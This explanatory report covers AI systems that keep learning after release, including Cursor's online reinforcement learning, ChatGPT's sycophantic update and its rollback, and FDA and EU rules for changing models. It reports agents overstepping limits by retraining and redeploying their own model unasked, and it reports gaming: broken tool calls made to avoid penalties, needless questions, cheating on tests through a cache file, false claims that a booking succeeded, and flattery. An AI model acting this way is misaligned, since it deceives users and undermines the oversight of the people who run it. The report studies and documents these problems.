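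*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) shows that an agent can complete a task unsafely, save the method as a skill and reuse it later. The paper's safeguard, SafeEvolve, blocks the spread of such skills, and a second version keeps the agent almost as useful as one that learns without the safeguard. This suggests that a system can avoid the large loss of usefulness caused by remembered refusals, at least for skills, by controlling what an agent may save and reuse.

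### Retraining during routine maintenance

In all of these experiments, people had decided that the agent should learn, but the security firm Irregular studied an agent that retrained a model without being asked. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes a system in which one open model powered both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The agent's task was to fix incorrect answers from the application. It identified the shared model as the source of the problem, trained it further and deployed the new version. The new version also powered future runs of the agent itself.

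Irregular found two lasting side effects of such updates. A retrained model could absorb sensitive information and later reproduce it without access to the source, and it could lose a refusal it had learned earlier. Both affected every service that used the model.

In these controlled experiments, the agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the means of deployment. The results show that an agent can do this during routine work, but not how often it happens in real companies. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had the tools for it, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or code suggested it, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

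Training and deploying a model can each be a normal part of an engineer's job, so Irregular recommends deciding in advance whether an agent may modify the model at all, and separately evaluating and approving any resulting model.

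## Retraining on users' reactions: Cursor's coding model and ChatGPT

Most of the agents in those safety studies learned from test tasks or simulated customers, but Cursor and OpenAI have changed the weights of models in widely used products based on real users' reactions. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has released new versions of its coding model as often as every five hours, each trained on people's reactions to the one before. OpenAI added ChatGPT users' ratings to the training of an update in April 2025, and withdrew it within days because the model flattered people.

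OpenAI's staff designed, trained, tested and released the new version of ChatGPT, and users' ratings were only one of the inputs, so ChatGPT did not update itself. Cursor's practice is closer to a self-update because a largely automated loop retrains the model on data from its own use, although engineers built the loop and decide what it rewards.

Both companies ran into *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to earn a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

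### Tab and the value of saying nothing

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, when Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain described the training in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*.

In their simplified example, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

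$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the suggestion's length.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users probably accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. A reward of 0 for silence makes sense because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing.

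This kind of training needs fresh data after every update, because it estimates how the current version's choices affect the reward. Cursor therefore had to keep releasing new versions to users, and each round took one and a half to two hours.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is a much larger model that works as an agent. It reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. Cursor trains it mainly on simulated coding tasks, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that it is far easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. In March 2026 they described an additional stage of training on real use ("RL" stands for reinforcement learning):

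1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version.
2. Its software turns the users' responses into rewards.
3. A training program calculates how to adjust all the model's weights and makes the changes.
4. Cursor runs the new version through its test suites and looks for significant losses. One of the suites is CursorBench, which consists of engineering tasks drawn mostly from the company's own code.
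5. If the results are good, Cursor deploys the new checkpoint, and the cycle begins again.

Sleep-Time Training has no gate like the fourth step. That step could still miss gradual drift, because it compares each version only with the last, as the household agent's tests do. Jackson and colleagues do not mention a person reviewing each checkpoint.

They also don't list the signals that go into the reward. Federico Cassano, the research lead on a later version, Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that Cursor looks for signs that the user was "happy or sad" about the model's output. He declined to describe the rewards in more detail.

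In a simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and the training program can compare the attempts. In real use, the user sees one attempt, so each reaction carries less information and Cursor needs very large batches. A bad attempt also wastes the user's time. According to Cassano, the model has to be good before training on real use starts, because nobody would use a bad one long enough to train it.

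Cursor measured the results with A/B tests, which give different versions of a product to different groups of users. For Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the time users wait) fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no starting rates or margins of error. If the changes are relative and 10% of users had previously sent a dissatisfied follow-up, that share would have fallen to about 9.7%.

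These gains are modest, and the first two show only that users accepted the work, which may still have been incorrect. An edit with a security hole stays in the code if nobody notices the hole. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and many bugs take much longer to appear. Part of the reward comes from the model's edits, so the A/B tests partly measured whether training had achieved its own target.

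### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer learned at least two ways of avoiding a bad reward without doing better work.

The first involved tool calls, the structured requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call. Composer then began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

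Jackson and colleagues write that the model did this deliberately, but the discarding rule could produce the behaviour without planning. Ordinary attempts at hard tasks often earned negative rewards, so training made them less likely. The rule kept the broken calls out of training, so their share could grow as the share of ordinary attempts shrank. The engineers fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the training data as negative examples. They don't say how they discovered the problem.

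The model's second trick was to ask the user a question instead of making a risky edit. The reward for editing depended on the code the model wrote, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Under Tab's simplified reward, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance would earn −0.05 on average, while a question, like silence, would earn 0. The model would do better by asking even when the request was clear. A reward of 0 for making no edit suits Tab but not an agent, because a user who asked for a repair and got a question still has a broken program.

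A flat penalty for questions could have made Composer ask too rarely, and Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous. According to Jackson and colleagues, the flaw was that the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited, so the editing rate would have dropped steeply without a correction. Staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate was stable. They haven't published the new formula.

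### Later changes at Cursor

With Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor added a way to correct individual mistakes. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls and one is to a tool that doesn't exist, the mistake barely affects the reward for the whole task. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. As in OpenClaw-RL, the model then learns to respond without the hint as it would have with it.

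In a mid-2026 talk, recorded in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), Lee Robinson of Cursor described a slower use of feedback. Users rate answers and leave comments, Cursor sorts the weaknesses they report, and A/B tests show which version people prefer. The company uses this feedback to write better tests and harder training tasks. Among other things, the tests now cover when an agent should ask for clarification and when it should trust what the user has already confirmed. Such a test could catch needless questions before a release, if someone has decided how many are too many.

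SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and the product became Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). Grok 4.5, a joint model from Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit, came out in July, and its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how developers and agents work together, according to Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.5*. Neither that announcement nor the one for Composer 2.5 mentions the five-hour cycle, so it is unclear whether Cursor still uses it.

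In March, Jackson and colleagues expected that as agents took on longer tasks, users would respond less often but would judge a finished result instead of one edit. Cassano also expected the interval between versions to grow. Jackson and colleagues were also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Such a version would learn from far fewer people, so one company's bad habits could affect it more.

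### What OpenAI added to ChatGPT's reward

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in April 2025. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). For each update, staff test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. Training includes reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, based on criteria such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them.

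The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests.

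A new reward can do this even while the old one stays in place. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training on the main reward alone would favour the frank answer. But if predicted thumbs-ups count for 30% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training favours flattery.

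OpenAI said in its first post about the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Besides flattering users, the finished model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

### Good numbers and a bad feeling

The results of OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good. The tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

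OpenAI then tested several versions on small numbers of users. A version known internally as HH was the clear winner. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

This trial could not provide much independent evidence. In its A/B tests, OpenAI tracks thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons between answers, and how much people use the product. Staff had just trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, so good ratings were to be expected whether it had become more useful or more flattering.

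OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, an informal step it calls a "vibe check". Some said this model felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users. Three employees said the team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

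On either account, there were doubts before the release. OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against doubts that its staff couldn't quantify, and it released the model because the trial users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. The decision was less obviously wrong at the time if testers often had vague doubts about updates that turned out well, but OpenAI doesn't say how often that happened.

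### The withdrawal

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished it the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Many of the most vocal users immediately complained that it was praising them excessively. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

On Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem without changing the model's weights. On Monday, the company began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

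The previous version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic, so restoring it did not remove the problem, which had probably been growing for at least two releases. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. The company did not go further back because it would have lost GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

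Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Case reports can't establish that the chatbot caused the crises. The HH version of ChatGPT was in use for only a few days, but the GG version remained the default after the rollback.

OpenAI changed several of its release rules:

- Someone must explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Problems with deception, hallucination (made-up information), reliability or personality can now stop one.
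- The company committed to blocking a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when the A/B tests look good.
- Sycophancy tests became part of the release process, and hands-on testing was to carry more weight.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

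In its first post, OpenAI had also promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight when using feedback. This is sensible, but the trial suggests it isn't enough, because users had also come back to HH more often.

The commercial pressure continued. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

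### Staff at Cursor and OpenAI

Cursor's engineers found that Composer was asking too many questions because they were tracking how often it edited code. They could see when that rate changed and adjust the reward while releases continued. OpenAI's testers noticed something the company wasn't measuring. Cursor's problem was certainly easier to count, and its staff may have been no more attentive than OpenAI's.

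Cursor's fast updates help when a fault is easy to measure, since a corrected reward can reach users within hours. They could do more harm when a fault is harder to measure, as sycophancy is. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the release to conclude that something was wrong. At one version every five hours, Composer could go through 14 updates in that time, each trained on users' reactions to the previous one. Staff would then have to decide which of the 14 to go back to.

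### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on live use gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that the cheating is less likely to succeed. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users "trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempt to cheat becomes something like a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

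The last claim is true but adds little to the argument, since reward hacking is what happens when the reward does not capture what people want. Composer's two tricks don't support the argument well either. The discarding rule kept users' reactions to the broken calls out of the training data. In the case of the questions, Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring and do not mention user complaints. Staff can also monitor simulated training. Cursor later used AI monitoring tools to catch Composer 2.5 cheating on simulated tasks, for example by recovering a deleted part of a program from a leftover cache file.

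Like Cursor, the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), about a video recommendation system, argues that direct feedback from users reduces reward hacking. Its evidence is that training on this feedback raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training with a separate model that scores the recommendations. But people can spend longer on an app than they would like, so more watch time doesn't show that the system serves them better.

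Meta tested an argument close to Cursor's on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) took their feedback from the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so they first trained a model to predict which answers would get one. They then trained three versions of the chatbot, all with rewards for helpfulness and safety. Two of them were also rewarded for predicted hearts, one with a small weight and the other with a larger one. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

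Hearts rose by 9.7% with the small weight and by 28% with the larger one. The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly". With too much weight on hearts, the model learned to end its answers with "Bye! Sending Love!", probably because people often use a heart to close a conversation. According to the paper's introduction, helpfulness and safety held up, but in its results both scores fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight.

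In the live test, users gave out more hearts after the change, and the company had to rely on its other rewards to limit the damage. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts because new users who gave more of them were also more likely to still be using the chatbot a week or two later. But a reaction that predicts whether people will return doesn't necessarily show that the answers were good for them. The heart predictor also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal. An attempt to filter such examples out of its training data made little difference.

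ChatGPT's case offers Cursor some support, because real users exposed the flattery within two days, after OpenAI's tests and trial had missed it. But they exposed it through public complaints, which staff read and acted on. The ratings in the trial had been favourable, so a training loop that used only ratings would have continued to reinforce the flattery.

Programmers are probably better judges of Composer than ChatGPT's users are of advice about their lives, because they can run the code and see whether it works. But they can only mark down failures they can see. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model was supposed to book tickets, but the booking tool returned an error that the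 user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the trip wasn't a good idea. If a user doesn't check, a coding agent could likewise earn undeserved approval by saying that tests passed when it never ran them.

Averages can hide this sort of behaviour. In one experiment, users asked for personal advice, and the researchers had most of them reward sound advice and a minority reward encouragement of harmful plans. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the others appropriate advice. An A/B test that reported average satisfaction would show an improvement.

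The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, and the model they used is old and small by late 2026 standards. The experiments therefore show what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how often this happens in products. The results of the attempted remedies are still relevant to any company that relies on test suites between releases. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Adding ordinary safety examples to training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but raised the model's scores on safety tests.

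## Approving changes in advance: medical devices and the EU AI Act

Cursor and OpenAI decided for themselves when a retrained model was ready for users. A company that sells medical software in the United States usually needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before putting it on the market, and normally needs it again for each significant change. This process suits a machine that changes every few years better than software that could improve every month.

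US and EU law now offer similar ways to avoid this. The company submits a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. An assessor approves the plan together with the product, and the company can then make those changes without a new review each time.

### Locked and adaptive algorithms

FDA set out the idea in 2019 in a discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*. A *locked* algorithm does not change with use and always gives the same result for the same input. An *adaptive* algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so the same scan may get different results before and after an update. The algorithms FDA had authorised until then were typically locked.

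These definitions concern behaviour, so an agent with frozen weights is not locked if its own notes change its answers.

The FDA proposed that a manufacturer define a "region of potential changes" around the original product and explain how the algorithm would stay within it as it learned. The region could not include every kind of change. For example, software that uses photographs to manage the healing of scars could not become a tool for diagnosing melanoma under the same plan, because mistakes would be far more dangerous.

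The FDA said it might need new legal powers for this. Congress authorised such plans in a 2022 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

### What goes into a plan

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the detailed advice. FDA reissued it in August 2025 under the same title. In both editions, a *predetermined change control plan* has three parts. The details below come from the 2024 edition.

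The plan begins by describing the modifications. The FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer might plan to retrain its model on more patients, support another company's scanners or add the patient's age as an input. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will make the updates, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

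The FDA has become more cautious about what a plan may include. In 2019 it thought a plan might extend a device to a new group of patients. By 2024 it generally wanted devices to stay limited to the patients and conditions they were approved for, because it found it hard to judge in advance whether a device would be safe and effective for others.

The second part is a protocol for making the modifications. The manufacturer explains where new data will come from, what will trigger retraining, which tests the new version must pass and how users will learn of the change. It sets the pass marks in advance and keeps the test data away from the people developing the model. If a modification fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot fix the problem, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the modification.

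The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the previous version and the original. Comparing it with the original guards against gradual drift. Cursor's published account doesn't mention this comparison, and the household agent's nightly tests don't include it.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each modification, how one modification might affect another, and their combined effect. The manufacturer therefore has to consider interactions between updates, but it does so before making the changes, so the assessment is partly a forecast.

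Plans are optional. In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar, staff explained that manufacturers can still submit each significant change separately.

### Automatic updates and unplanned abilities

The guidance covers updates that software makes by itself, which FDA also calls continuous learning, but FDA has said only that it will consider plans for them. It describes these updates as more complex, suggests that manufacturers limit how far an automatic update can go, and recommends discussing the plan with FDA staff beforehand. US rules could therefore allow a device that learns in use, but its manufacturer has little indication of what FDA would accept.

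China is stricter. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, its regulator does not allow devices to learn adaptively while in use. A manufacturer that retrains a model on new data has to submit it for review if its performance shows a statistically significant difference from the last registered version. Whether a retrained model needs review therefore depends partly on the size of the test, because a small test can miss a real difference.

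A US manufacturer will probably need a new authorisation before making a significant change that is outside its plan or doesn't follow the protocol. The guidance is only advice, but an authorised plan has legal force. Selling a device that departs from its plan can break the law, and FDA can seek to have it seized.

The FDA illustrates the boundary with a hypothetical intensive-care alarm. The software analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure, and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the alarm's sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original's. A retrained version that gives fewer false alarms and stays within that margin needs no new review.

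In another version of the example, retraining leaves the false alarms and sensitivity unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins. The company needs a new authorisation to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The ability might well save lives, but an alarm that detects emergencies accurately could still predict them poorly.

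### The second version of Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, is one of the few devices whose plan and first update are both public. It analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. It classifies each scan as either suggestive of IPF or inconclusive.

In its clearance summary, FDA (2025) lists three permitted kinds of change: a different model architecture, new training data, and extra inputs such as age, sex and breathing tests. The software must keep its original inputs and perform no worse than before, within a margin. FDA cleared the plan on 7 November 2025 and noted in its letter that manufacturers must review and approve design changes themselves, even those FDA does not review.

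*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update. The paper dates the plan to the device's original authorisation, but FDA's summary presents it as an addition in 2025. Version 2 combines the old model with a new one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath). If these details are missing, the software uses version 1.

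The researchers, who include Imvaria's chief executive, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Fibresolve is intended for thin-slice scans, and 137 of the patients had these.

| Result | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| IPF detected, thin-slice scans | 22 of 40 (55.0%) | 23 of 40 (57.5%) |
| Other diseases correctly not flagged, thin-slice scans | 80 of 97 (82.5%) | 82 of 97 (84.5%) |
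| IPF detected, all scans | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other diseases correctly not flagged, all scans | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

On the scans that matter most, version 2 detected one more case of IPF and raised two fewer false alarms. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that these differences could easily be due to chance. But the plan requires showing only *non-inferiority*, meaning that the new version is not worse by more than a set margin. Across all scans, version 2's sensitivity was 3.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher, so it passed comfortably.

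The non-inferiority margin was ten percentage points, which is generous. In a large enough test, a version that detected 32% of IPF cases could count as non-inferior to version 1, which detects 41%, even though it would detect about a fifth fewer patients. For a change of architecture, the public summary describes a comparison with the prior version, which from version 3 onward will no longer be the original. Losses could therefore accumulate across versions, but not for long, because each version must also show sensitivity above 30% and correctly leave more than 80% of patients without IPF unflagged.

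The test also can't show how well either version works on newer scanners. In FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the review behind the original authorisation, staff saw only "a small probable benefit". The scans in that review dated from 2005 to 2018, and results on newer equipment might differ, so FDA required a further study with modern images. Version 2's test used the same scans, which makes the comparison between versions fair. Using these patients for many more updates would also make them a weaker test, as with the household agent's reserved tasks.

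Imvaria trained the new Fibresolve model on data from the same development patients as version 1, so the system did not learn from use. The update was a conventional software release that needed no new FDA review.

### Few plans and mostly locked devices

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of 794 (5.4%) had such a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). The researchers call this a possible missed opportunity and say manufacturers face barriers that nobody has yet identified. One possible reason for the low number is that a company has to know, before the product is on sale, what it will want to change and how to test the change.

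Outsiders can't always tell what the FDA has approved. Of the 43 plans, 90% publicly listed the modifications, 83% reported a protocol and 72% reported an impact assessment.

Probably few of the plans involve learning in use, though the number is unclear. *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising adaptive medical AI, reports that manufacturers generally lock devices once they are authorised. The FDA had authorised over 1,500 devices that use machine learning by June 2026, so there is plenty of experience with medical AI, but little of it involves devices that update themselves.

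Drift can affect locked devices too, since patients and equipment change even if the model doesn't. According to *AEGIS*, the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline because it is not a reportable event. A hospital may report a missed diagnosis that harmed someone, but if a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% over two years, there may be no single event to report.

### Learning systems under the EU AI Act

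The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest product rules on *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the original assessment.

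This resembles the FDA's approach, but the Act is much less detailed. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define the planned changes. A narrow reading might require a list of specific modifications with pass marks, but a broad one might accept a statement that the system will adapt to its users while staying above a certain accuracy. The paper also notes that EU medical device law has no direct equivalent of a substantial modification, so a manufacturer may have to judge the same update under two different tests.

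For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including recruitment, the company that provides the system carries out its own assessment. In those cases, the exception requires the company to plan ahead and document its plan, but no outsider has to approve the plan before the system starts learning.

Article 15(4) deals with *feedback loops*, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Suppose a recruitment tool ranks applicants and learns from how well the people hired perform. If it wrongly gives low ranks to people who have taken a career break, employers will hire few of them, and the tool will receive little evidence of its mistake. Its records could then reinforce the error even if they are accurate.

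The Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible, and to address any feedback loops with suitable measures. An employer using the recruitment tool could interview some randomly chosen low-ranked applicants and add the results to the training data. This would take time, and the Act doesn't specify how much effort is enough.

The article describes the shop agent's problem well, because the agent's late refunds produced the grateful replies it then learned from. But a refund agent, like most coding assistants and personal agents, would probably not count as high-risk, so neither article would apply to it.

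Neither article applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Regulators or courts will therefore take some time to settle how much detail a plan for a learning system needs.

### Models whose changes nobody can list

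Fibresolve is an easy case for advance approval because it has one task and two possible outputs, and nearly all the patients in its test had surgical samples available to support the diagnosis. A general-purpose model can write code, discuss an illness and send emails, and its developer cannot list everything it might learn from a year of use.

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, an article in the online journal Lawfare, law professor Wilf-Townsend (2025) explains why existing rules may not suit models that keep learning after release. Some rules, including parts of the AI Act and California's SB 53, apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, which serves as a rough measure of what a model can do. That measure becomes less reliable if a model gains abilities after release. A night of Sleep-Time Training, for example, uses a negligible amount of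 computing power compared with these thresholds.

Regulators would also learn less from an audit before release. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a model that slowly gains dangerous knowledge of biology while working in a drug company or university laboratory. A user might wear down a model's safeguards, on purpose or by accident. He calls his predictions speculative, but the loss of refusals in Shao and colleagues' coding models is evidence that safeguards can wear down by accident.

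Under FDA's approach, the manufacturer of the improved alarm needed a new review because it wanted to sell the alarm for a new purpose. This approach would be harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which has no comparably narrow purpose. An ability to help with cyberattacks would matter even if the company never advertised it. A rule for such models would need to be based on what they can do, and someone would have to test for abilities that nobody planned.

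Wilf-Townsend also asks who should be liable when a changed model causes harm. In his example, a developer takes effective steps to prevent its model from discriminating by race. A second company adapts the model for insurance, and an insurance agent then uses it in a way that unintentionally teaches it to discriminate. The agent may have had no means of noticing the change, and the developer, which could have tested for discrimination, may never have seen that version of the model.

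Under the FDA's system, the manufacturer is responsible for following the plan, even if the device adapts to each hospital. This keeps responsibility with the company that knows how to test the device. The system would be harder to apply to an open model that users retrain on their own computers, because the developer may not know about the changes.

For a model run by its own developer, the protocol could be more useful than the list of modifications. The developer could commit in advance to which data the model may learn from, which weights may change and which tests every version must pass against a fixed original. This would mean approving a method of change instead of particular changes, which goes further than FDA's guidance. Its value would depend on the tests, since those coding models would have passed tests that covered only coding.

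Wilf-Townsend expects pressure to monitor models continuously, inspect individual users' versions and limit how developers let models change. Inspecting a version that has learned from one person's emails could reveal a great deal about that person. Limiting what the model can learn would reduce that intrusion, but it would also reduce the benefit of a model that adapts to its user.

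## Proposals for monitoring, rollback and human approval

For agents whose changes nobody can list in advance, researchers have proposed limits on each update, tests that follow an agent over months, and human approval before new notes or weights take effect. Most of these ideas remain proposals, and the evidence for them comes from small experiments and simulations.

### Test results that go out of date

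The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to explain the basic problem. CodeBot updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, evaluators confirm that it refuses to write malware. After release, some users object to its refusals, saying they are security professionals testing their own systems, and many are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it will learn that people who object usually have a good reason, and it will refuse less often. Six months later, the evaluators' report no longer describes how CodeBot behaves, even though nobody has attacked the system.

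Evaluators could keep testing CodeBot, but it would also learn from the tests, and could start to behave more cautiously whenever a conversation looks like a test. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) proposes switching off a system's learning during each test.

An agent's notes make it harder to test, even when its weights stay frozen. Over months of work, the notes grow to depend on one another. For example, a complaint in February leads to a rule in March, which leads to an exception in May. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) points out that testers can invent a memory of the same size before release but would struggle to invent one with the same chains of cause and effect.

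Learning after deployment can override safety training. It also weakens the filtering of training data, because an agent that keeps learning could pick up dangerous material that developers left out. A malicious user could supply this material one piece at a time, which is harder for a filter to detect than a complete dataset.

### How values could change in use

The essay describes three ways in which an agent's goals and values could change after release.

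One route is poor generalisation from the agent's work. Developers choose training tasks with some care, but an agent that learns in use trains on whatever job people give it. The essay compares this with employees who become less honest about how they spend their time when their pay depends on billable hours. What an agent learns from one job can also affect its behaviour elsewhere. Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a model that began to talk more about goblins after its developer rewarded a "Nerdy" personality. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a more serious case, in which training a model to write insecure code led it to say, in answer to unrelated questions, that AI should enslave humanity. This route has more experimental evidence than the other two, including the finding that agents refused less as they learned from ordinary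 tasks.

An agent's values could also change when it stores its own reflections. Suppose the shop's agent notices that being helpful to a customer sometimes conflicts with being frank, and concludes that helpfulness should come first. An ordinary chatbot would lose that conclusion when the conversation ended, but an agent that saves it will start every later task from it. The essay's particular concern is *value systematisation*, in which an agent starts treating its separate values as examples of one simpler and broader value, much as a person with ordinary moral views might become a utilitarian. This could improve the agent's values or make them appalling.

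The essay acknowledges that other researchers doubt this will happen, because an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. It counters that planning already involves asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing, and that some developers encourage deeper reflection. For example, Anthropic's constitution for Claude expresses the hope that Claude will endorse its values after careful thought. These arguments are reasonable, but the essay cites no experiment in which a deployed agent's values changed in this way.

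The third route is spread between copies. If many copies of an agent share a memory store or a weight update, a value that one copy acquires can reach all of them. The essay draws on researcher Alex Mallen's argument that values concerned with gaining influence are the most likely to spread, since an agent that has them has a reason to pass them on. So far the known cases are indirect. Some chatbot personas have persuaded users to post prompts online that recreate the persona in other people's conversations.

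### Following an agent over months

Ideally, evaluators would test a system after every update. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible for systems that update often and separately for each user, and propose studying how learning progresses over time.

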